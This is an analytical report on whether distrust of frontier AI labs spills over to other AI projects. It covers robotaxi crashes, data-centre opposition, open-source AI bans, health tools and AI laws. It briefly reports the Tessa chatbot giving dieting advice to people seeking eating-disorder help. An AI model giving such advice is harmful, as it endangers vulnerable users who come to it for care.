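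Choi and colleagues attribute the lost sales to trust in AI. They think shoppers credited AI with having processed a large volume of reviews, and so took its list of weaknesses more seriously. When the summary contained only praise, the AI label did not reduce purchases. The experiment did not measure what shoppers were thinking, and each group made few purchases. Still, a fall in sales after an AI label appears is not enough to show that people distrust AI. The product was also a car, and nobody has run an experiment of this size on patients choosing whether to let software read a scan.

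### Who has cut back?

There is no clear evidence that any age group or political party has cut its use of AI. Young adults are among the most hostile to it, yet only 16% of Generation Z told Quinnipiac in March that they had never used it, compared with 39% of baby boomers. Quinnipiac did not publish the same breakdown for 2025, so use among the young could have fallen, but only from a very high level.

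Only some ChatGPT users clearly cut back, and they cut back on ChatGPT specifically. Uninstalls jumped the day after the Pentagon deal, when the app had not changed, so OpenAI's conduct set off that wave. The slower losses before and after had more to do with the product and its rivals.

Reluctance about medical AI looks different, because people rated the doctors lower even though the advertisements named no lab. Some participants may have been thinking of OpenAI, but a simpler reading is that they wanted a doctor's own judgement. Few want to keep AI out completely. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 3% on AI alone.

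## Did the crashes of Uber's and Cruise's driverless cars harm Waymo?

Driverless taxis give a cleaner test than chatbots do because Uber and Cruise had serious accidents on known dates while Waymo kept running its own separate system. Waymo sells driverless rides and belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind. If one company's accident makes people avoid its competitors' AI, Waymo should have lost support, permits or passengers after each accident.

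### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

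Uber halted its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then, with the woman still underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

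Cruise's first statements to journalists and first written reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop. Cruise replied that it had shared the entire video (Axios, *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust*, 2023). A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

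The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident. Cruise took all 950 of its American cars off the road, and both co-founders resigned. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

### Fear before and after

The American motoring organisation AAA has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figures below come from Korosec, *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Teslarati (2024) and Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

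| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, weeks after the Tempe death | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise accident | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise accident | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

Fear of self-driving cars rose by 10 points between AAA's surveys before and after the Tempe death. The April survey had about 1,000 people, so the rise is too large to be chance. The rise was larger among millennials, from 49% to 64%. But AAA had no comparison group, and a Tesla on Autopilot crashed and killed its driver five days after Herzberg died, so that crash may have caused some of the increase.

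Fear also changes a lot without a robotaxi accident. It fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023. After the Cruise accident, it was 2 points lower than a year before. The 2018 and 2024 levels are not directly comparable because 7% of drivers were unsure in April 2018 and 25% in 2024, which suggests that AAA changed how it offered that answer.

Any backlash to the Cruise accident should have been strongest in San Francisco, where it happened. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares how the city's voters answered the same question in September 2023, just before the accident, and in July 2025. Support for driverless taxis rose from 44% to 67%, and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF is an advocacy group that supports driverless cars, but a professional pollster ran the 2025 survey of 802 voters. Nobody asked the question in between, so support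 could have dropped in late 2023 and recovered.

One possible reason Tempe frightened people more than Cruise is that the Tempe death looked like a failure of the technology, because the car did not recognise a person in the road. Much of the coverage of the Cruise accident was about the company hiding that its car had dragged a woman. In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, people generalised an algorithm's failure more than a human's. The difference between Tempe and Cruise fits that result if people blamed Cruise's staff for hiding the dragging. But this is only a suggestion from two cases, which also differed in other ways. Herzberg's was the first death of its kind, and the woman in San Francisco survived.

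### Permits

Regulators treated Waymo separately from Uber and Cruise. Arizona's ban after the Tempe death covered only Uber. In October 2018 California gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars without a safety driver, and that December Waymo began selling rides near Phoenix. Investors also kept funding driverless cars. Honda and SoftBank together put $5 billion into Cruise in 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

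A few competitors suspended testing after the Tempe crash. Toyota paused its American road tests, partly out of concern for its test drivers' feelings, and the start-up nuTonomy paused its tests in Boston at the city's request. Waymo kept testing, and its chief executive said publicly that its cars would have handled the situation.

Before the Cruise accident, San Francisco had objected to Cruise and Waymo together. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides who may charge for rides, let both companies sell driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. The city asked the commission to suspend the decision and then to reconsider it, according to a list of filings kept by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The city had complaints about both companies. The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*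 describes a Cruise car that drove into wet concrete and a Waymo car that stopped between a fire engine and a burning car.

The state nevertheless suspended only Cruise. In March 2024 the CPUC let Waymo charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles and on the peninsula south of San Francisco, over local governments' objections. San Francisco also became more receptive to Waymo, and in 2025 it welcomed the company to Market Street, the city's main downtown street, which it had closed to private cars. In August 2026 the CPUC approved a Waymo service area covering 18 counties.

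Each company needs its own permits, so a regulator can punish one without restricting the others. The European moratorium on GM crops, by contrast, stopped every new applicant.

### Paid rides

Waymo provided fewer than 1 million trips in 2023 and 4 million in 2024, the first full year after the Cruise accident, according to Contrary Research. By June 2025 it provided more than 250,000 a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo ran a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas by then.

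These figures rule out a collapse in demand but not a smaller loss, because ride counts are a poor measure of demand when a company can't meet it. Until June 2024 people in San Francisco had to join a waiting list, and nearly 300,000 had done so. If 1,000 people a day wanted a ride and Waymo had cars for only 200, the Cruise accident could have put off 100 of the 1,000 without reducing the number of rides.

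Waymo may also have gained from the accident, because passengers in San Francisco who still wanted a driverless taxi could no longer use Cruise and had to use Waymo. That would be the competition effect, although no published figures show how many switched.

### De Freitas's argument

De Freitas, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, argues that people who see one AI system fail lose trust in other systems, citing the Cruise accident as one example. He also argues that people tend to blame AI first when something goes wrong. The accident illustrates this second point well, since a human driver hit the woman before the taxi did. But Cruise earned much of the blame through its conduct afterwards.

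Waymo's growth doesn't refute De Freitas's claim, which is about trust, because a company can grow while most people distrust it. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 U.S. adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 5% said they had ridden in one (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Waymo can provide many times more rides by serving people who were never very frightened. Among those who had ridden, 40% were very or extremely comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding may have reassured people, or people who were already comfortable may have been more likely to ride.

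The AAA surveys are a fairer test. Those taken after Uber's crash in Tempe support De Freitas, but those taken after Cruise's crash don't. Even the results after Tempe don't show that people feared Waymo in particular, because AAA asked about self-driving cars in general.

Accidents aren't needed to explain much of the fear of driverless cars. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that in May, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7% thought the opposite. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study found that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, as Axios San Francisco (2026) reported in July. People who avoid Waymo because they think it is more dangerous than an ordinary taxi are now probably mistaken. Fear was more reasonable in 2018, when there was much less evidence either way.

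Britain has never had a fatal robotaxi accident, but 73% of Britons are uneasy about driverless cars, according to YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. Familiarity seems to affect attitudes more than crashes do. About 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% elsewhere, InsideEVs reported. Waymo may have chosen cities that were already friendlier to robotaxis, though San Francisco was not friendly to them in 2023.

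### Waymo's own accidents

Cruise's accident could also have harmed Waymo later, by making people quicker to think badly of it when its own cars had accidents. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known San Francisco shop cat. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Video later showed that the cat had been beside a front tyre for nearly 30 seconds before that, while a person crouched by the car trying to coax it out. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has a precarious road ahead* compared this with Cruise, which had also given an account of its accident that video contradicted. The article also describes a concert audience of 8,000 falling silent when a Waymo car appeared in a music video.

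Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at San Francisco junctions during power cuts in December 2025. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 cars after one drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio and ended up in a creek. It also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that opinion of Waymo worsened in 2026, while more Americans said they would consider using it. In San Francisco, more voters were still positive than negative about self-driving cars. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, carried by Mass Transit, 42% called the cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. Waymo's rides in California dropped in July and August to about 9% below June's weekly rate, then reached a record in September. Hubbard links the dip to the freeway pause, which made the service less useful regardless of what people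 thought of it.

There is some sign of a backlash against Waymo, but little evidence connects it with Cruise. Waymo's own cars killed the cat and blocked the junctions, and people can object to that without remembering Cruise. A researcher could look for delayed harm by checking whether Waymo's reputation fell further in cities where Cruise had operated than in cities where it had not.

Overall, the evidence suggests that Uber's crash in Tempe made Americans more afraid of driverless cars for at least a year, that the Cruise crash had little lasting effect on opinion, and that neither visibly harmed Waymo's permits or ridership. Waymo may still have lost a small number of passengers in its early years.

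Distrust of large companies and of AI may matter more to Waymo now than either accident. In the Chronicle poll, self-described progressives were the most hostile group, with 25% holding positive views and 30% negative, compared with 54% and 10% of moderates. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, suspects that progressives are reacting partly to corporations in general or to AI. That would be the kind of spillover that worries makers of medical software. But progressives' hostility could equally come from concern about jobs, since unions representing drivers lobby for tighter limits on the cars. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

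### Attacks, bans and laws for every operator

The clearest case of one company's accident turning someone against another comes from Arizona. In December 2018 The New York Times reported roughly two dozen attacks on Waymo vehicles in Chandler over two years, including slashed tyres and thrown rocks. One man pointed a revolver at a Waymo car and the safety driver inside. He told police that he despised driverless cars, and mentioned the woman killed by an Uber car in Tempe.

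Later attacks had less to do with other companies' accidents. A crowd burned a Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown during Lunar New Year celebrations in February 2024, four months after the Cruise accident, but no clear motive emerged. In June 2025, people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Waymo suspended service in the area, and Hubbard notes that the protests held down its California rides until September.

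Politicians have also tried to keep the cars out. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car, which would defeat the purpose of going driverless. In February 2026, New York's governor dropped a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. These efforts apply to every company, but Waymo has the most to lose because it is the largest. Voters who wanted a ban on self-driving cars mostly gave reasons related to safety and trust, according to The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*.

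California has also written rules that apply to every operator. A law signed in September 2024, the year after the Cruise accident, lets police issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, and requires companies to move their cars out of an emergency area when officials tell them to. Those duties took effect in July 2026. The same month, California congressman Kevin Mullin proposed similar federal rules, including a live emergency hotline, and San Francisco's mayor backed him, according to GrowSF.

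Waymo now has to follow rules that Cruise's conduct helped to bring about. But Waymo's cars had also blocked fire engines, so lawmakers had reason enough to act on Waymo's record alone. The rules also burden Waymo much less than a ban would, and a company that already answers emergency calls quickly has little to change.

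## Have security, safety and public-interest projects been caught up in the backlash?

Waymo belongs to one of the world's largest technology companies, so people who resent those companies have an obvious reason to resent it. Universities, volunteer programmers and charities have much less in common with frontier labs, yet several have met fierce opposition to projects that involve AI. Opposition alone doesn't show that anger at the labs has spilled over to these projects. The evidence for spillover is good when opponents give the labs' conduct as a reason, weaker when they only compare the project with something the labs do, and absent when their complaints would apply whoever ran the project.

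### A research centre in Michigan

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, plan to build a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township. The university says its scientists would use their part for work such as discovering drugs and predicting extreme weather. One of the university's existing AI tools examines brain tissue during surgery and has cut the rate of cancer left behind from 1 in 4 to 1 in 25.

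Opponents call the centre a data centre and want to stop it. In November 2026, the university's governing board voted seven to one to approve $785 million for construction. Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*, describes objections about land, noise, electricity, water and Native American burial sites. At full size the centre could use 650,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 2,000 American households. The university doesn't have to follow local zoning rules and pays no property tax. The one board member who voted no complained that the university had not properly consulted local residents.

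Another objection, to the weapons research, has nothing to do with frontier labs. Los Alamos would get 85% of the floor space and use it mostly for classified work on nuclear weapons, according to *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (Rohde, 2026). Someone who opposes nuclear weapons could reject the centre without having any opinion about AI.

Some of the township's decisions suggest that it objected to the site more than to the technology. In February 2026 its leaders told the university that they would prefer the centre at Willow Run, a former bomber factory nearby. But the township had once approved an Amazon distribution centre for the university's chosen site, and the university says that project was larger and would have brought far more traffic. Concern about land and traffic therefore can't fully explain the opposition. A warehouse would have used much less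 water and power, though, and Amazon would have paid property tax.

There is better evidence that hostility to commercial data centres spread to this one. Rohde lists its resemblance to them among residents' concerns, and News From The States reports that opposition came as commercial data centres appeared across Michigan. One of these is OpenAI's Stargate site in Saline Township, in the same county. Saline's board rejected the plan in September 2025, and the developers sued two days later. The township settled and construction went ahead, according to *Americans are angry about data centers. Politicians are feeling the pressure* (Coster and Volcovici, 2026). People in Ypsilanti had a nearby example of a frontier lab and its partners building a data centre despite local objections.

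The research centre has also run into a general restriction on data centres. In April 2026 the local utilities authority stopped supplying water to new data centre projects while it studied their effects. *University of Michigan Mailer Promises Its Data Center Isn’t Really a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) reports that the university threatened legal action, arguing that this discriminated against data centres. Yet the university later sent residents postcards saying that the building was "NOT a commercial data center" and would not support streaming, social media or online shopping.

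The university seems to have tried to separate the centre from AI as well. The partners announced it as an "AI research center" in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *University of Michigan, Lab to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* (2024), but the university now calls it a "research computing center". The new name has not ended opposition from the township, whose leaders promised on the night of the vote to keep fighting.

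One reason may be that the comparison with data centres is partly fair. The word "nuclear", which hospitals dropped from MRI, wrongly suggested radioactivity, but the computing centre would need a great deal of power and water. The university says it would use less than a tenth of the energy of commercial data centres, but that is true only of giant ones such as Saline's. Its planned maximum of 100 megawatts is more than many ordinary data centres use.

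The case shows that opposition to commercial data centres has spilled over to the university's project, but it shows only an indirect link to anger at the labs. That link could be stronger than the public record suggests, because residents who are angry about both water use and OpenAI have good reason to talk about water, since officials can act on that complaint but not on one about OpenAI. The backlash has not stopped the project, and the university still expects to start construction in late 2027.

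### Volunteers who ban AI-written code

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Volunteers write and check much of it, and companies and governments depend on it. Some open-source projects now refuse contributions made with AI.

Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has one of the best-known bans. Its council approved the ban unanimously in April 2024, according to an announcement by the developer Michał Górny. Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* lists quality and ethics among its reasons. Its ethical objections are that commercial AI projects violate copyright to train their models, use huge amounts of energy and water, and harm workers.

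Gentoo's ban is unusually direct evidence because a public-interest project gave the conduct of AI companies as a written reason to reject AI. But worries about poor quality and copyright might have led to the ban anyway. The council can also reconsider if someone presents a tool without these problems, and a model trained only on freely licensed code might qualify.

Few projects go as far as Gentoo. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found 281 AI policies among 2,000 popular projects and 36 well-known projects and organisations. About 83% of the policies permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, and 15% (about 42) banned it. In another study, *You can contribute if you* (2026), 16 projects gave legal uncertainty over copyright as a reason for their ban, while 8 rejected AI on ethical principle. The study suggests that projects with ethical objections are less likely to relent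 as the technology improves.

RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, found that most policies focus on practical problems, mainly the burden on reviewers and the quality of code. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) points out that AI has made code much easier to write but not to check. A volunteer may spend an evening finding out that code a stranger produced in two minutes doesn't work. But RedMonk also sees philosophical objections becoming more common as bans spread from operating systems to programs such as the image editor GIMP.

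When a project bans AI-written code on ethical grounds, it is partly boycotting the frontier labs, because people who write code with AI often use the labs' own products. The ban becomes spillover of distrust in the labs when it also excludes code from a model that no frontier lab made.

### Security flaws in curl

Volunteers on the curl project have reacted to AI at its worst and at its best. curl is a free program that moves data across the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A serious flaw could expose a large share of the world's computers.

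In January 2026, the curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws because so many were worthless and written by AI, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. At about the same time, AI scanners from several companies, including OpenAI, were finding real problems, which led to 200 to 300 fixes by May. The project welcomed these findings. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, put more blame on people who submitted unchecked reports than on AI.

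The worthless reports almost disappeared in spring 2026, but the accurate ones that replaced them came faster than the team could handle. By October about ten were arriving a day, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October. He explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the team now makes people report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that outsiders can help. It also limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

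The anger at AI companies in this case comes from outsiders. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that many opponents of AI tell him to ignore flaws that AI found and not to let "big AI" control the project. This is the clearest example of people using resentment of AI companies as an argument against a use of AI that protects the public. We have only Stenberg's account, and he doesn't say how many of these critics there are.

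They did not persuade him. A flaw is just as dangerous whoever finds it, so ignoring the reports would leave curl's users exposed. It would also mean ignoring nearly everyone, because all of the hundreds of reports that curl received over the previous few months had involved some use of AI.

A week or so later, another curl maintainer enrolled the project in a free scanning service run by Anthropic. The service reported 45 security flaws in one email. The curl team agreed that 5 were security flaws, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. He complains about the work and doesn't mention Anthropic's reputation.

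### An encyclopedia, a charity and a health service

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles for mobile readers who opted in. Volunteer editors objected within days, and the foundation paused the trial. Most worried about mistakes and Wikipedia's reputation as a careful source, and some resented being told so late. The closest any of them came to criticizing AI companies was one editor's comment that the foundation did not need to copy Google's AI summaries. The summaries came from an open model by Cohere, a Canadian company that attracts little public anger.

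The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa in 2023 after it gave dieting advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. The charity was also closing its telephone helpline, soon after the staff had voted to form a union. Complaints about the advice and the closure were both about the charity's own decisions. Researchers had designed Tessa to give scripted answers, and an earlier trial found that it reduced women's worries about their weight. The company that ran it later added generative AI, which writes new answers. The charity lost the tool because of this new feature, not because of a scandal elsewhere.

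In 2025, Britain's health service paused work on Foresight, a model that researchers were training to predict illnesses using the records of about 57 million people, with names removed. Family doctors' organisations complained that nobody had consulted them about using records collected for Covid-19 research. Foresight was built on a model from Meta, so the doctors could have objected to the link with a frontier lab, but their main complaint was about consent.

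### Groups that test AI for safety

Organisations that test AI systems for danger often depend on the labs for access, and some take funding from them. These ties seem likely to hurt the organisations, but there is no clear public case of one losing staff, access or funding because of anger at the labs.

The nearest example involves Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. In January 2025, mathematicians who had written problems for its FrontierMath test learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems. Some said they might not have taken part had they known. Their concern was reasonable, since a company that has seen the problems could get a better score. Epoch admitted it should have been more open. It still found enough mathematicians to write a harder set of problems, which it released that July.

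Government testers have faced suspicion over ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the US standards agency had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to its new AI safety institute. They reportedly objected to his ties to the movement, not to his time at OpenAI. He got the job a month later.

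### Uses that spread quietly

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In the 2026 season through early September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry. The center's use of AI has met little visible opposition, which fits the wide support for AI forecasting in Pew's survey.

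If anger at frontier labs spread to everything they make, Google DeepMind's storm-forecasting model should have been an early target, because news reports openly credit the company's AI. But people at risk from a storm see a forecast from the National Hurricane Center, and human forecasters still decide what goes in it.

The AI used for breast screening in Sweden is very similar to the hospital software in the earlier example. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. A small Dutch company made the software.

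The trial is weak evidence of how women would react today, because recruitment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, before most people had heard of frontier labs. Swedes may also trust their health service more than Americans trust theirs.

### Who pays, and who benefits?

The table compares the main cases by what the project cost the people in a position to resist it.

| Case | Who could resist | What it cost them | Link to anger at frontier labs |
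|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan computing centre | Neighbours and the township | Water, power, land and control | Indirect, through data centres |
| Gentoo's ban | Volunteer developers | Time spent checking code | Stated as one of several reasons |
| AI reports to curl | The curl team | Time spent checking reports | Stated by outsiders, but had no effect |
| Wikipedia summaries | Volunteer editors | Risk to Wikipedia's reputation | Slight |
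| Tessa chatbot | Users and helpline staff | Harmful advice and lost jobs | None visible |
| Foresight | Family doctors | Control over patients' records | None visible |
| Hurricane forecasts | Forecasters | Little | None visible, although a lab built the model |
| Swedish breast screening | Radiologists and patients | Little | None visible |

Neither the word "AI" nor a tie to a lab distinguishes the contested projects from the uncontested ones. The hurricane model has both and is welcome. The Michigan centre has no known tie to a lab and has dropped "AI" from its name, but it is still unpopular. In experiments, the "AI" label lowered people's opinion of doctors and products, but the participants had nothing else at stake.

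The effect on experts' workload explains the pattern better. Breast screening and curl both use AI to point out possible problems for an expert to check. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan, so AI could replace some of that work, and interim results showed a 44% cut in scan-reading workload. At curl, AI reports added to the work of a small team that was already struggling to keep up.

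It also matters whether the people burdened by a project benefit from it. A woman in Ypsilanti Township would live beside the computing centre, while any new cancer drug would help patients everywhere. Someone in the path of a hurricane gets a better forecast and gives up nothing for it. The same was true of Hawaii's papaya growers, who defended a GM crop because it had saved their orchards.

This explanation comes from only eight cases, most of which are known because somebody protested. Cases without a public protest are harder to find, such as a clinic that decides against an AI tool for fear of complaints or a patient who quietly asks for a human reader.

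## How does the backlash shape laws that also cover beneficial AI?

Lawmakers can stop a project that none of its neighbours oppose, and they can act on public anger even if it never changes which tools people use. How much a law harms useful tools depends on whom it covers. Category-wide rules apply to everyone who does a certain thing, such as building a large data centre or offering therapy by chatbot, while targeted rules apply only to the largest AI developers.

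### New York's pause on data centres

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centres. According to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, her executive order requires the state's environmental department to set aside applications for discretionary permits, which it can choose whether to grant, from any data centre that uses or could use 50 megawatts or more. The department can still approve applications it had judged complete before 14 July.

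The order is narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. It leaves local permits alone, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). But the pause could last longer than the one-year maximum reported in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). It ends only when the state finishes an environmental study, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order sets no deadline for that study.

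Hochul exempted sites used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing. The research exemption explicitly covers biomedical work, and the education exemption covers Empire AI, a consortium that runs shared computers for New York's universities. The Michigan computing centre would probably have qualified for the research exemption, but the local pause on water connections in Ypsilanti applied to it.

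These exemptions protect buildings rather than uses of AI. The small company that wrote the hospital's breast-screening software probably rents computers from a commercial cloud provider, whose data centre is not mainly for medicine. If a shortage of data centres raised rents, the company would pay more, but one state's pause can't raise them much because the company can use computers anywhere in the country. New York also had very few data centres to begin with, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, although developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts' worth to its grid.

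Before Hochul acted, the legislature passed a broader bill, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. It would stop all new state environmental permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. The summary in Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* mentions no exemption for research or medicine. The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

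King (2026) reported in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* that Hochul's stated reasons were utility bills, water and noise. She didn't cite the conduct of any AI company. The coalition NY Renews (2026), which campaigned for the bill, objected to pollution and water use, but also to threatened jobs and to how little working people gain. The threat to jobs comes from AI rather than from data centers, so some support for the bill probably came from general hostility to AI, even though its text deals with power and water.

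Local governments have gone further than the states. By July they had adopted more than 100 moratoria on data centres, while legislators in more than 30 states had filed over 300 data-centre bills this year, according to the law firm Linklaters. Local moratoria usually work through zoning, which sorts buildings by type, so a town board that pauses "data centres" may also restrict a university's computers without having considered them.

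### Bans on AI therapy

Some states have banned specific uses of AI. In August 2025 Illinois barred anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material, but not research. Nevada had passed a similar ban in June.

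Illinois lawmakers cited the behaviour of AI products, in particular chatbots that had given dangerous advice to people in crisis. Some of the best-known cases involved general chatbots not designed for therapy. But the state's ban on AI therapy without a therapist in charge also covers tools that researchers designed and tested for that purpose, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, about half of whom were given Therabot. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among the users with depression, a much larger improvement than in the comparison group. That group was on a waiting list, which tends to make a treatment look more effective, and the researchers monitored the conversations. Still, Dartmouth would break the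 law if it offered Therabot to the public in Illinois without a therapist in charge.

The Illinois law comes closest of these laws to category contagion, because the failures of one set of products led to restrictions on a different, better-tested set. But Illinois also forbids unlicensed people to offer therapy, regardless of skill, so the state may have just applied its usual rule to machines. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 that allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are AI, and restricted advertising and the sale of users' data.

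### Laws for the largest developers

California took the targeted approach in September 2025 with SB 53. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

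New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour deadline for reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

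Laws like these need few exemptions because the thresholds already leave out nearly everyone. Many university hospitals take in far more than $500 million a year, so the revenue test alone would not protect public projects, but no hospital uses anywhere near 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also exempted colleges doing academic research. California's SB 53 restricts the labs but also started planning for a public computing cluster for researchers, which could help the labs' poorer rivals.

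California's lawmakers mildly criticized the companies' conduct. They wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had begun publishing safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she mainly criticized the federal government for failing to act.

The table applies each kind of law to three tools.

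| Law | Breast-screening software | Therabot | Note-writing assistant on a lab's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's data-centre pause | Possibly higher computing costs | Possibly higher computing costs | Possibly higher computing costs |
| Illinois's therapy ban | Not covered | Banned for public use without a licensed therapist | Allowed in therapy if the client agrees to the recording |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Not covered | Not covered | The lab is covered, but the hospital is not |

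### What voters have asked for

The ABC News report on the October poll found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres, and that opposition was even higher when people considered their own community. Dislike of AI doesn't fully explain this opposition. Since 57% called AI bad for society, at least 9% of Americans oppose new data centres without calling AI bad. The true figure is larger unless everyone who thinks AI is bad also opposes data centres.

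In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In a Pew survey the same year, 58% worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far. Neither question was about which companies the rules should cover, so supporters of a law covering all AI companies and supporters of a targeted law can both cite these majorities.

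The October poll hints that limits on data centres may be easier to pass than frontier laws. Only a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, the most extreme disaster that worries supporters of frontier laws. Twice as many oppose data centres, which people can see and a town board can refuse. But 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, a danger the frontier laws do address.

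AI's role in the 2026 midterm elections is easier to trace in campaign money than in votes. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI law. The group's ads attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts, rather than the law, apparently because the group didn't expect voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

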